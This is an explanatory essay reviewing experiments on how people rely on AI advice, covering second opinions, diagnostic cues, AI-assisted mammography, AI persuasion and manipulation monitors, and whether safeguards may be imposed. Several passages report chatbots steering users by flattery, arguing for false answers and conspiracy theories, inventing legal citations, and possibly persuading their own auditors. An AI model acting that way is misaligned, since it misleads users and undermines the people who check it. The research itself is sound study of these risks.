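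AI systems can lose their independence in the same way. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors work through written cases with a version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the model's diagnoses before giving their own. Others answered first and then entered their answers into the model, which was supposed to analyze the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of the cases where the doctor went first and 3 percent of those where the model went first, apparently because the doctor's answers had influenced the model's.

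The second opinion still helped. Doctors scored 75 percent on their own, 82 percent after the model's second opinion, and 85 percent when the model went first. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance. But the model alone scored 87 percent, so doctors could improve just by moving toward its answers, which would not protect them when the model was wrong.

Engineers have long known that advisors who work separately may still make the same mistakes. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) cite a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Amoei and colleagues propose that before adopting an AI tool, hospitals measure how often it and their doctors are wrong on the same cases. They also propose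 that when a doctor and the AI disagree, a second doctor who has seen neither answer review the case.

Such an audit would require many cases. In the paper's worked example, a hospital accepts the tool only if it can be confident that shared errors are no more than 1.2 times as common as chance would produce. Shared errors are so rare that a truly independent pair would pass an audit of 1,000 cases only 3 percent of the time, and an audit of 20,000 cases 60 percent of the time. A hospital could set a looser limit, but it would then accept more shared errors.

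### Showing a second opinion every time

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) report three experiments on what people do with a second opinion. Participants recruited online decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI gave its answer for each review and was right on 15.

In the first experiment, with 428 people, one group saw only the AI's answers. Three other groups also saw the judgment of another worker, who had read the review without the AI's help. The researchers had chosen these workers by how often they agreed with the AI. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

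| | High-agreement workers | Medium-agreement workers | Low-agreement workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 77% | 50% | 30% |
| Disagreed when the AI was right | 18% | 49% | 69% |
| Disagreed when the AI was wrong | 40% | 53% | 73% |
| Were right themselves | 72% | 52% | 42% |

In all three groups, second opinions reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, with no clear change in accuracy. With high-agreement workers, overreliance fell by 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the rise in underreliance affected more decisions than the fall in overreliance. If those effects stayed the same with other AIs, second opinions on every item would raise accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about a third of the time.

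The table may explain why accuracy didn't improve. Medium- and low-agreement workers disagreed with the AI almost as often when it was right as when it was wrong, so their disagreement was almost no help in judging whether the AI was right. The low-agreement workers did worse than a coin toss. Only the high-agreement workers gave participants a useful cue, and even they were wrong in more than half of the disagreements.

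Participants also became less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers when the other worker agreed with it. Agreement gave them no reason to doubt those answers, so the second opinion seems to have made them more distrustful in general.

Another problem is that half of the participants finished in under three minutes, although the 20 reviews ran to nearly 6,000 words. Most participants can't have read them properly, so they had little basis for deciding who was right. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people skimming than about people trying to settle a disagreement, though a lot of office work probably involves similar skimming.

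The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the stated source of a second opinion mattered. Researchers told some participants that the opinion came from another worker and others that it came from another AI, but all the opinions came from the same human workers. The label made no clear difference. Underreliance rose in all four groups that got second opinions, and overreliance clearly fell in three. This time accuracy was clearly lower in two of the four groups than among people who saw only the AI's answers. A real second AI would probably have shared more of the first one's errors than the workers did.

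In the third experiment, 336 people either saw only the AI's answers or could also click a button to request another worker's opinion. Only about a third of those with the button used it. Among everyone who had the button, underreliance rose, while the fall in overreliance could have been due to chance.

The results look better for the 31 people who asked at least once for the opinion of a high-agreement worker. Lu and colleagues compared them with people of similar age, education and other characteristics who had no button. Overreliance was 47 percent among those who asked and 61 percent in the comparison group, with no clear increase in underreliance. Accuracy was 73 percent among those who asked and 69 percent in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. The 44 people who asked for a low-agreement worker's opinion also overrelied less, but they rejected more right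 answers.

This comparison is weaker than the others because people decided for themselves whether to ask for a second opinion. Someone who clicks the button may be more careful or suspicious than someone of the same age and education who doesn't, and might have caught more errors even without the second opinion. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing that many people never asked. Even if the benefit is real, it reaches only the minority who ask.

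### A traffic light for doctors

A tool can instead combine several second opinions into a simple signal. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, their follow-up to the trial in which wrong advice misled trained doctors. Seventy-two physicians each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six.

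Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two cues:

- **A benchmark figure:** ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case.
- **A traffic light:** a colored signal and a numerical rating for the particular recommendation, based on the average confidence of three models.

According to the trial's registration, the light was red when the three models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange when it was higher, and green only when all three were 100 percent confident. The three opinions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which was also the model that had given the advice.

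Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging for built-in safeguards, since the cues came with every recommendation. All 72 physicians had completed at least ten hours of training in using language models, so the trial shows that a safeguard can add something to training, but not whether it would work without training or better than training.

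It also can't separate the effects of the two cues, although only the light could show physicians which recommendations to doubt. The 7.6 points don't measure how many errors physicians caught, because the score covers the quality of their reasoning as well as their final diagnoses.

The traffic light may have looked better in this trial than it would in a hospital, because the three models were rating errors that researchers had planted in the advice. They may be worse at detecting mistakes they would make themselves, and leading models share many of those. A trial using the model's own natural errors would be a stricter test. It should also include far fewer errors, since physicians have unusually good reason to pay attention to a warning light when half of all recommendations are wrong.

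### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast cancer screening requires second opinions on a large scale. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. In Germany they work independently, and a consensus conference may settle difficult cases.

Double reading is meant to find more cancers without sending many more healthy women for further tests, but it still misses some cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures from 2011 to 2016, when screening with two readers found 70 to 72 percent of cancers. Some of the missed cancers may not have been visible yet, but AI software can correctly classify about half of the cancers that are diagnosed between screenings.

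The main drawback of double reading is the time it takes radiologists. Two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, so a program that finds five cancers per 1,000 women needs 2,000 readings to find them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer. Many programs have too few radiologists, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries find double reading hard to sustain.

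Researchers have therefore tested whether AI can do some of the reading. The largest randomized trial, MASAI, assigned 105,915 Swedish women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score and provided the radiologists with decision support. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or medium scores, about 90 percent of the total, and two read the rest. Only the doubtful cases received a second human opinion, in line with what Buçinca and colleagues recommended for forced steps.

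*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, with 44 percent less reading work and no significant increase in false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the false-alarm rate was 1.5 percent in both groups.

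Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better measure of what the readers missed. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the AI group had 12 percent fewer of these. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI support was no worse. Most women in the AI group had only one radiologist, who might have relied too much on a low risk score. If so, this did not increase the number of missed cancers overall.

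Other studies also found that screening with AI detected more cancers, though their designs make them weaker evidence. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the German and Danish figures.

| Study | Comparison | Cancers per 1,000 without AI | Cancers per 1,000 with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Randomized groups | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| AI-STREAM, Korea | One radiologist, with or without AI support | 5.0 | 5.7 |
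| PRAIM, Germany | Groups not randomized | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Danish national program | Before and after AI | 7.0 | 8.2 |

ScreenTrustCAD, another trial, comes closest to testing AI as an ordinary second reader. One radiologist and an AI together found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95 percent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). A radiologist working with the AI may therefore find a few cancers that the AI would miss, but the figures are too close to be sure. The trial also tested the AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. The conference discussed any mammogram with a high enough AI score, even if both radiologists had cleared it, and this worked better than double reading alone.

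Amoei and colleagues cite research showing that lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. But screening programs have several advantages over the people who judged film reviews in three minutes. Their readers are experts who can examine the evidence themselves, a conference can settle disagreements, and the program learns how many cancers it missed when they appear later. Someone who asks two chatbots about a contract usually has none of these advantages.

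## Whether either protection holds as AI becomes more persuasive

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI can look at the mammogram again. People who consult a chatbot often have little to go on except what it tells them, and chatbots have become very good at arguing. That is the basis of an argument for relying on built-in safeguards instead of vigilance:

1. To catch wrong advice, a vigilant user needs cues that separate it from right advice.
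2. As AI becomes more persuasive, those cues get weaker.
3. Built-in safeguards do not depend on the cues.
4. Safeguards will therefore hold up better than vigilance as AI improves.

### Learning from an AI's mistakes

Users can judge an AI's answer by cues in the answer itself or by the AI's past record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested both. Participants answered 30 hard two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and did no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. The chatbot was right on all of the first four questions for some participants, and on two or none for others. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The instructions told participants that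 the chatbot might be wrong and that they should think critically.

The table shows how often people switched to the chatbot's answer on the fifth question. In the first two experiments, they had felt unsure about this question. In the third, they had answered it correctly and were 95 percent confident on average.

| | Chatbot right on all four earlier questions | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|
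| **Unsure, with feedback** | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| **Unsure, no feedback** | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| **Sure and correct, with feedback** | 67% | – | 21% |
| **Sure and correct, no feedback** | 38% | – | 48% |

People who learned the correct answer after each conversation became warier of a bad advisor. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not clearly make people warier.

The content of an answer helped people judge whether it was right only when they already knew something about the question. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, which were about questions people felt sure of, the chatbot persuaded them 84 percent of the time when it was right and 57 percent of the time when it was wrong, a discrimination (d′) of about 0.8. On the fifth question, which they were unsure about, people in the first experiment accepted 76 percent of the chatbot's true claims and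 82 percent of its false ones, so they could not tell the two apart.

These results support the claim that vigilance needs cues, with one exception. People can make it a rule to check every drug dose or legal citation, so that the topic prompts the check however convincing the AI's argument is. The animation that made Australians warier of asking ChatGPT risky health questions taught something similar. But such a rule is really a procedure that people impose on themselves, and it fails whenever they forget it.

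### How persuasive AI has become

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against people with proven skill in persuasion. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The AI models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how far each persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about something else.

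| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI, held to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to a similar speed and length, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. These limits reduced the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

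Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, which leaves no time to check them. Participants hardly noticed when claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But people make many decisions immediately. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had talked about something else, those who had talked with an AI gave 21 pence more, and those who had talked with a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more.

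*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), an earlier study with older models, found that several changes that made AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Software that the team had validated against professional fact-checkers rated 466,769 of the models' claims and found about 81 percent mostly accurate overall.

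| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | −16 for one version of GPT-4o |
| A newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful past conversations (open models) | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
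| Telling a model to invent information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

Other factors mattered less than many people had feared. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, and tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The researchers estimated the effect of the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training at 15.9 points, with 30 percent of claims inaccurate.

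The last row of the table shows that telling a model to lie did not make it more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making many claims. If so, a developer could remove many of the falsehoods without making the AI much less convincing.

### Good arguments and bad ones

These shifts in political opinion are not in themselves overreliance, because someone who changes their mind after hearing a sound argument from a chatbot has relied on it appropriately. An AI that was persuasive only when it was right would solve the problem of underreliance without causing overreliance.

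To test whether persuasion makes people more or less accurate, researchers need questions with known answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. A human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded, which made the comparison tougher than in earlier work. In an experiment by Salvi and others, for example, language models also beat human persuaders, but nobody was paid for success.

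| | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | 85% | 89% |
| Chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it | 35% | 46% |
| Change in accuracy from truthful persuasion | +7.8 points | +12.2 points |
| Change in accuracy from deceptive persuasion | −7.8 points | −15.1 points |

The last two rows compare accuracy with that of people who took the quiz alone. If *e* is the share of questions on which the AI argues for a wrong answer, and the effects stay the same, Claude's persuasion raises accuracy overall when

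12.2(1 − *e*) > 15.1*e*, or *e* < 12.2/27.3, which is about 45 percent.

People would gain about 9.5 points with an AI that is wrong on one question in ten. A persuasive AI therefore helps on average if it is usually right and nobody has told it to mislead, although each of its errors does more damage.

The quiz also allows a rough test of whether persuasive AI weakens people's cues. By the signal detection formulas, discrimination was about 1.4 with human persuaders and 1.3 with Claude, while the threshold for rejecting an answer rose from about 0.3 to 0.55. So Claude mostly made people more willing to accept whatever it argued for, and barely reduced their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. These figures are approximate because people would have chosen many of the same answers without a persuader.

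Jones and colleagues' results suggest a larger loss of discrimination, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. In their fourth experiment, people accepted 65 percent of true claims and 33 percent of false ones from human persuaders, compared with 78 percent and 63 percent from GPT-5. Discrimination was about 0.8 with humans and 0.4 with GPT-5, though this difference could be due to chance.

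Arguments can also help people judge whether an AI is right. In the third experiment, some people got only a message stating the supposedly correct answer. On the first four questions, which they had felt sure about, people without feedback accepted this message about as often when it was wrong (32 percent) as when it was right (25 percent). Those who could discuss the answer with the chatbot accepted 48 percent of its wrong answers and 81 percent of its right ones. Discussion made people more open to persuasion, but it also helped them recognize a weak case on a subject they knew. The comparison is imperfect because each person's chatbot was either always right or always wrong on those questions.

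The evidence is less encouraging when the subject is unclear. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. Fact-checking software rated 91 percent of the theories as false. The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the AI argued for, in points on a 100-point scale.

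| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The AI was not consistently more persuasive when its arguments were accurate. In the two GPT-4o experiments shown here, people even rated the misleading arguments as stronger than the accurate ones.

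Two results suggest that people kept some of their caution. In the first experiment, arguments against a theory shifted 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, while arguments for one shifted only 7 percent by that much. In the experiment with the newer models, the share of people willing to post publicly in favor of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it. After the AI argued for one, that share rose by at most nine points, which could be chance. People may be more vigilant when their reputation is at stake than when they are only making up their own minds.

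### Labels, briefings and a lesson in being a chatbot

Telling people that they are talking to an AI is one way to restore a missing cue, but it has not worked well. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, cite Gallegos and colleagues (2025) and Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) as evidence that AI messages can remain persuasive when a label identifies them as AI-generated or possibly biased. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their study of expert persuaders, also note that labels have not reduced persuasion so far.

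The reason may be that people already know when they are dealing with an AI, and knowing this doesn't help them judge whether its arguments are right. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, nobody told participants whether their advisor was human, but 94 percent of those who had talked with the AI guessed correctly. The AI still persuaded people more often than humans did, 83 percent of the time compared with 65 percent.

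Labels that disclose an AI's motive have also had disappointing results. *AI Watchdog* cites a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed a chatbot steering them toward sponsored products, and "Sponsored" labels did not clearly reduce the steering's effect. In another experiment it cites, people who recognized that an assistant was steering them still often chose the promoted option.

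Fan and colleagues tried to teach people how language models work with an online tutorial in which the learner plays a model in training. The learner predicts the next word, imitates sample answers and then picks the reply that a human rater would prefer. The examples include manipulative messages and show how a model can use emotion and personal details to persuade. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI.

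Afterwards, all 274 participants talked with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older model. It asked them to donate to charity, tried to get money from them without giving a cause, or helped them book a hotel while promoting certain options. The odds of persuasion were 42 percent lower in the tutorial group. If the chatbot persuaded half of the untrained people, for example, it would persuade about 37 percent of the trained ones.

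This is weak evidence that vigilance can help. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99 (p = .045), so the true effect could be large or almost nothing. The test came immediately after the lesson, and nobody knows whether the effect would last a month or whether the lesson would work against a newer model.

It is also unclear whether the tutorial made people more discriminating. The chatbot persuaded fewer trained than untrained people in all three situations, including the request for a real charity, which looks like a general rise in resistance. But trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so lower trust alone can't explain the difference. Among those who did pay, trained people gave more than untrained people to the charity (an average of $72 versus $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 versus $61). Good judgment would produce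 this pattern, but people who paid are a selected group, and the payments may have varied by chance.

*AI Watchdog* tested a simpler kind of preparation. Before talking with the manipulative chatbot, some participants read a briefing on five kinds of manipulation, such as flattery and favoring a brand. They followed 60 percent of its manipulative recommendations, compared with 72 percent for people who got no help. Others read the briefing and also wrote a manipulative message, as players of the Bad News game do, and they followed 59 percent. With 30 people in each group, neither reduction was quite large enough to rule out chance. Fan and colleagues' effect may be similar in size, and being sure of either would take a much larger experiment.

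Other findings offer some hope that people can learn from experience. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people's willingness to follow Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, with no clear change for its right answers. After people stayed confident in a correct answer that Claude argued against, their rate of agreement with Claude fell from 73 to 61 percent. They may have learned more than Jones and colleagues' participants because they knew more to begin with (people who took the quiz alone got 70 percent right) and so had a better chance of noticing Claude's errors. Costello and colleagues also found that frequent AI users were harder to sway, although these users may differ from other people in many ways.

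### Safeguards that still rely on the user

Built-in safeguards don't need cues to set off a check, but users often need them to find anything wrong once the check begins.

Jones and colleagues' experiments show how a persuasive AI can overcome a forced step. Everyone answered each question before discussing it, as in the "answer first" design. Answering first may have helped, but the experiments had no group that skipped this step for comparison. In the third experiment, 42 percent of the people who talked with the chatbot still gave up a correct answer that they had felt almost sure of, compared with 17 percent when the AI only stated its answer. A tool that asks for the user's answer first may therefore protect people better if it doesn't let the AI argue afterwards, though people would also lose a discussion that helps them recognize a weak case.

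Second opinions from another AI have a different weakness, because the two systems often make the same mistakes. A human reviewer who reads the AI's explanation before looking at the evidence is as exposed to persuasion as the user was. In the study with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI with harmful aims could persuade the people who audit it.

Some checks require no suspicion or legal knowledge, and persuasive writing does not affect them. A program that looked up every citation in a database of court decisions would have caught the six precedents that a language model invented for the lawyers' brief. But it would not catch a wrong description of a real precedent.

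### A dog that barks at manipulation

A second AI could also watch the conversation. *AI Watchdog* describes such a monitor, an animated dog beside the chat window that barks when it detects manipulation. It then names the suspected tactic and asks the user to reconsider, without saying what to choose. A separate language model detects the manipulation, so users don't have to rely on the chatbot to report on itself.

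The study's dismissible warnings clearly reduced how often people followed manipulative recommendations, unlike the warnings that demanded a written reply. In one choice, half of the people without help booked a more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who got the dismissible warnings.

The warnings seem to have worked without making participants better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80 percent flagged none of the chatbot's scripted attempts. Those who got warnings did not flag clearly more than the others, and they did not report afterwards that the chatbot had been more manipulative. Flattery was especially hard to spot. Participants flagged only 4 percent of the flattering messages and followed 77 percent of the recommendations that came with them.

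This supports the idea that a safeguard can protect people who lack the cues they need to protect themselves. But the compliance figure covers only manipulative recommendations, so a warning that made people reject all advice would have looked just as successful.

The monitor also made mistakes, and its judgments matched the researchers' script on only about 80 percent of the chatbot's messages. In the group with dismissible warnings, each person saw 28 messages, ten of them scripted as manipulative. On average, the monitor missed 1.3 of the ten and gave false alarms on 4.1 of the other 18. Some of these were not true errors, because the chatbot did not always follow the script. But if manipulation were rarer and the error rates stayed the same, false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings.

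Suppose only one message in 100 is manipulative, and the monitor still catches 87 percent of those and flags 23 percent of the rest. In 1,000 messages it would catch about nine of the ten manipulative ones and give more than 220 false alarms, about 25 for every correct warning. Few people would keep reading the warnings. *AI Watchdog* cites research showing that people get used to warnings more slowly if their appearance varies, and that a mistaken monitor can steer people away from accurate information.

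### Limiting the AI itself

Developers can also build in safeguards that reduce how often the AI makes misleading arguments. Costello and colleagues tested this by telling standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 23 to 6 percent. Its power to promote the theories fell by almost two-thirds, from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its power to debunk them hardly changed (12.9 and 11.0 points).

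The instruction to be truthful reduced bad persuasion and left good persuasion nearly intact, as a good remedy should. Part of the effect came from refusals. In 15 percent of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without being told to be truthful. The researchers told it to promote the theories and allowed it to invent evidence, but it mostly argued against the theories, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted the theories as instructed, so this protection depends on each developer's choices.

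An instruction to be truthful has two limits. A model can mislead with true statements by leaving out context, and the truthful version of GPT-4o still increased belief in the theories a little. The instruction also depends on the model's ability to distinguish true claims from false ones. It can stop a model from deliberately inventing evidence, but it may not correct a drug dose that the model learned incorrectly.

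Limiting the speed and length of an AI's replies removed its advantage over the debaters, but participants also rated how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Like general distrust, such limits would reduce the influence of good arguments along with bad ones.

Correcting false claims afterwards may work better. In the first of Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who had heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory then talked with a second AI, which rebutted the false claims. Their belief dropped by 19 points and ended up about 6 points lower than before the experiment. In the experiment with the newer models, people also received corrections after conversations in which the AI had argued against a theory, and these corrections did not undo the benefit. Automatic corrections could be a useful safeguard for subjects where a second AI can look up the facts.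 Outside an experiment, though, no researcher would tell people that the first AI had misled them, and an AI that had the facts wrong could talk them out of a true belief just as easily.

### Rarer errors and weaker skills

As AI improves, its errors become rarer and more convincing, which makes vigilance harder to keep up. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot argued for a false answer on the fifth question. It persuaded 71 percent of the 21 people who had seen it make two mistakes and 96 percent of the 24 who had seen it make none. These groups are small, but the direction makes sense, since a good record gives people less reason to check.

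Even so, total harm can fall while users become much less vigilant. If an AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions and users accept half of its errors, they accept 50 wrong answers. If a more accurate and more persuasive AI is wrong on only ten and users accept 90 percent of its errors, they accept nine. Their overreliance rate has risen from 50 to 90 percent, but they are better off unless they now ask six times as many questions or use the AI for more dangerous ones.

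This reasoning applies to ordinary mistakes, but not when someone instructs an AI to mislead, because a more capable model can then do more damage. More accurate models won't make a company that wants to sell a hotel room or a campaign that wants votes any less interested in misleading people.

Rare errors also make safeguards less worthwhile, as the break-even point for forced pauses showed, though a built-in check still happens on the thousandth case.

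The other pressure is that using AI at all may leave people less able to do the task themselves. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some people worked on 12 fraction problems with GPT-5's help and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while those who had worked alone solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

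That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who had solved too few of the first 12 problems, but weak students who had the AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took before getting any help. Among the 585 people analyzed, the gap shrank to 71 versus 77 percent, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. A third experiment tested reading comprehension instead of arithmetic.

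Some of this gap may come from missed practice. The people without AI had just worked through 11 problems on their own, and many of the others had not. We also can't infer the effects of years of use from an effect measured after 15 minutes. But if people who rely on AI get less practice, fewer of them will be able to recognize a wrong answer.

If users' skills weakened, many safeguards would become less effective, as would vigilance. A user who has to answer before the AI does, explain an assumption or settle a disagreement between two advisors needs to understand the subject. So do colleagues who give second opinions, and they may be using the same AI for their own work.

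The argument that safeguards scale better is therefore strong only for checks that don't rely on the user's judgment, such as looking up a citation, and for reviewers who examine the evidence before hearing the AI's conclusion. It is much weaker for a pause or a prompt that leaves the decision to someone who has just heard a persuasive case for the wrong answer. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of safeguard as an AI becomes more persuasive, so this conclusion comes from combining results from quite different tasks.

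A safeguard could also protect the skills people need to stay vigilant. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had mainly asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had worked alone. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not explain the difference. But Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bastani and others in which high school students who practiced math with GPT-4 scored lower when they later worked without it. A version designed to guide students through the problems did less harm.

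## Whether safeguards may be imposed, and who would build them

Participants in Liu and colleagues' study could have asked GPT-5 for hints, but some mainly asked for answers and did worse once they lost access to it. A developer could remove that choice by building a tool that always gives hints first. Some philosophers think it can be right to impose such a tool on adults who would rather have the answer. It is less clear that any developer would want to build one.

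### Improving people's judgment without asking them

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good, as a seat belt law does. *Epistemic Paternalism* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2013) defends a version that concerns beliefs, in which someone interferes with how people look into a question, without consulting them, so that they judge it more accurately. A judge does this by keeping a defendant's earlier crimes from the jury. So does a health department that requires doctors to use a statistical model because doctors overrate their own diagnoses.

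The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People make systematic errors of judgment.
2. They are also overconfident, and underestimate how prone they are to these errors.
3. So they see why other people should take advice and use reasoning aids, but not why they should do so themselves.
4. Since people can't count on themselves to improve, the best hope is to constrain from outside what information they get and how they collect and evaluate it. In the chapter *Epistemic Paternalism Defined*, Ahlstrom-Vij argues that such constraints are properly called paternalistic.
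5. It is therefore sometimes right to impose such constraints.

The experiments on AI support the first step, although accepting a wrong answer from a very accurate AI does not always show bias. The bias blind spot supports the second step.

The third step is the weakest. When Sellier and colleagues offered business students a game that could improve their decisions, nearly all of them signed up. People also agree to constraints on their future behavior, as employees did when they committed part of their pay to a retirement account. But only about a third of Lu and colleagues' participants ever clicked the button for a second opinion. People may be willing to sign up once for a course or a plan, but not to make a small effort repeatedly.

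An AI tool could let users switch on a forced pause for, say, all medical questions. This wouldn't be paternalistic, because the users would have chosen the pause. But those who most needed it might never switch it on.

*Procedural justice and the problem of intellectual deference* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2014) considers how teachers could get students to listen to advice about bias. It draws on research into procedural justice, which concerns whether an authority treats people fairly. If fair treatment makes people more willing to listen, some will accept a remedy without having it imposed on them.

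Even if every step of the argument holds, it justifies only measures that work. Ahlstrom-Vij holds that whoever interferes must show, with good evidence, that the people affected will judge more accurately as a result. Going by the figures from the meal experiment, forcing users to think before every decision would fail this test when the AI is good. The traffic light for doctors is more likely to pass, since doctors who saw it scored higher.

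The argument for epistemic paternalism can also justify limiting people's freedom to reject an AI's answers. If people are biased and overconfident, that is a reason to stop them from overruling an accurate machine, which is why a health department might require the statistical model. Someone who accepts epistemic paternalism should favor more checking where people can catch the AI's errors, and less where they mostly reject its right answers.

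Many required checks can be justified without paternalism because they protect people other than the user. Hospitals and airlines can require checks because a wrong drug dose harms the patient and a needless engine shutdown endangers the passengers. The moral difficulty arises mainly when users would suffer the consequences of their own mistakes, as when they take a chatbot's advice on a holiday or a diet.

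### Autonomy and fallible designers

One reply to Ahlstrom-Vij is that adults are entitled to think a question through in their own way, even if they do it badly. On this view, a true belief is worth less to someone who holds it only because another person controlled what they could see.

The strength of this reply depends on the safeguard. An AI that withholds a doubtful answer denies users something they asked for. One that first asks users for their own answer makes them wait, but it also gets them to do more of their own thinking. Some philosophers therefore argue that interference can be legitimate on a reasonable understanding of autonomy. Experts might still resent having to answer first on a subject they know well, so a tool could let users skip the step once they have caught most planted errors.

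A second reply is that if overconfidence keeps people from seeing their own biases, it does the same to the programmers and regulators who design safeguards. Few of them can be sure that they know better than the users they want to correct. For example, governments that required the surgical checklist expected it to save many lives, but deaths did not clearly fall in Ontario.

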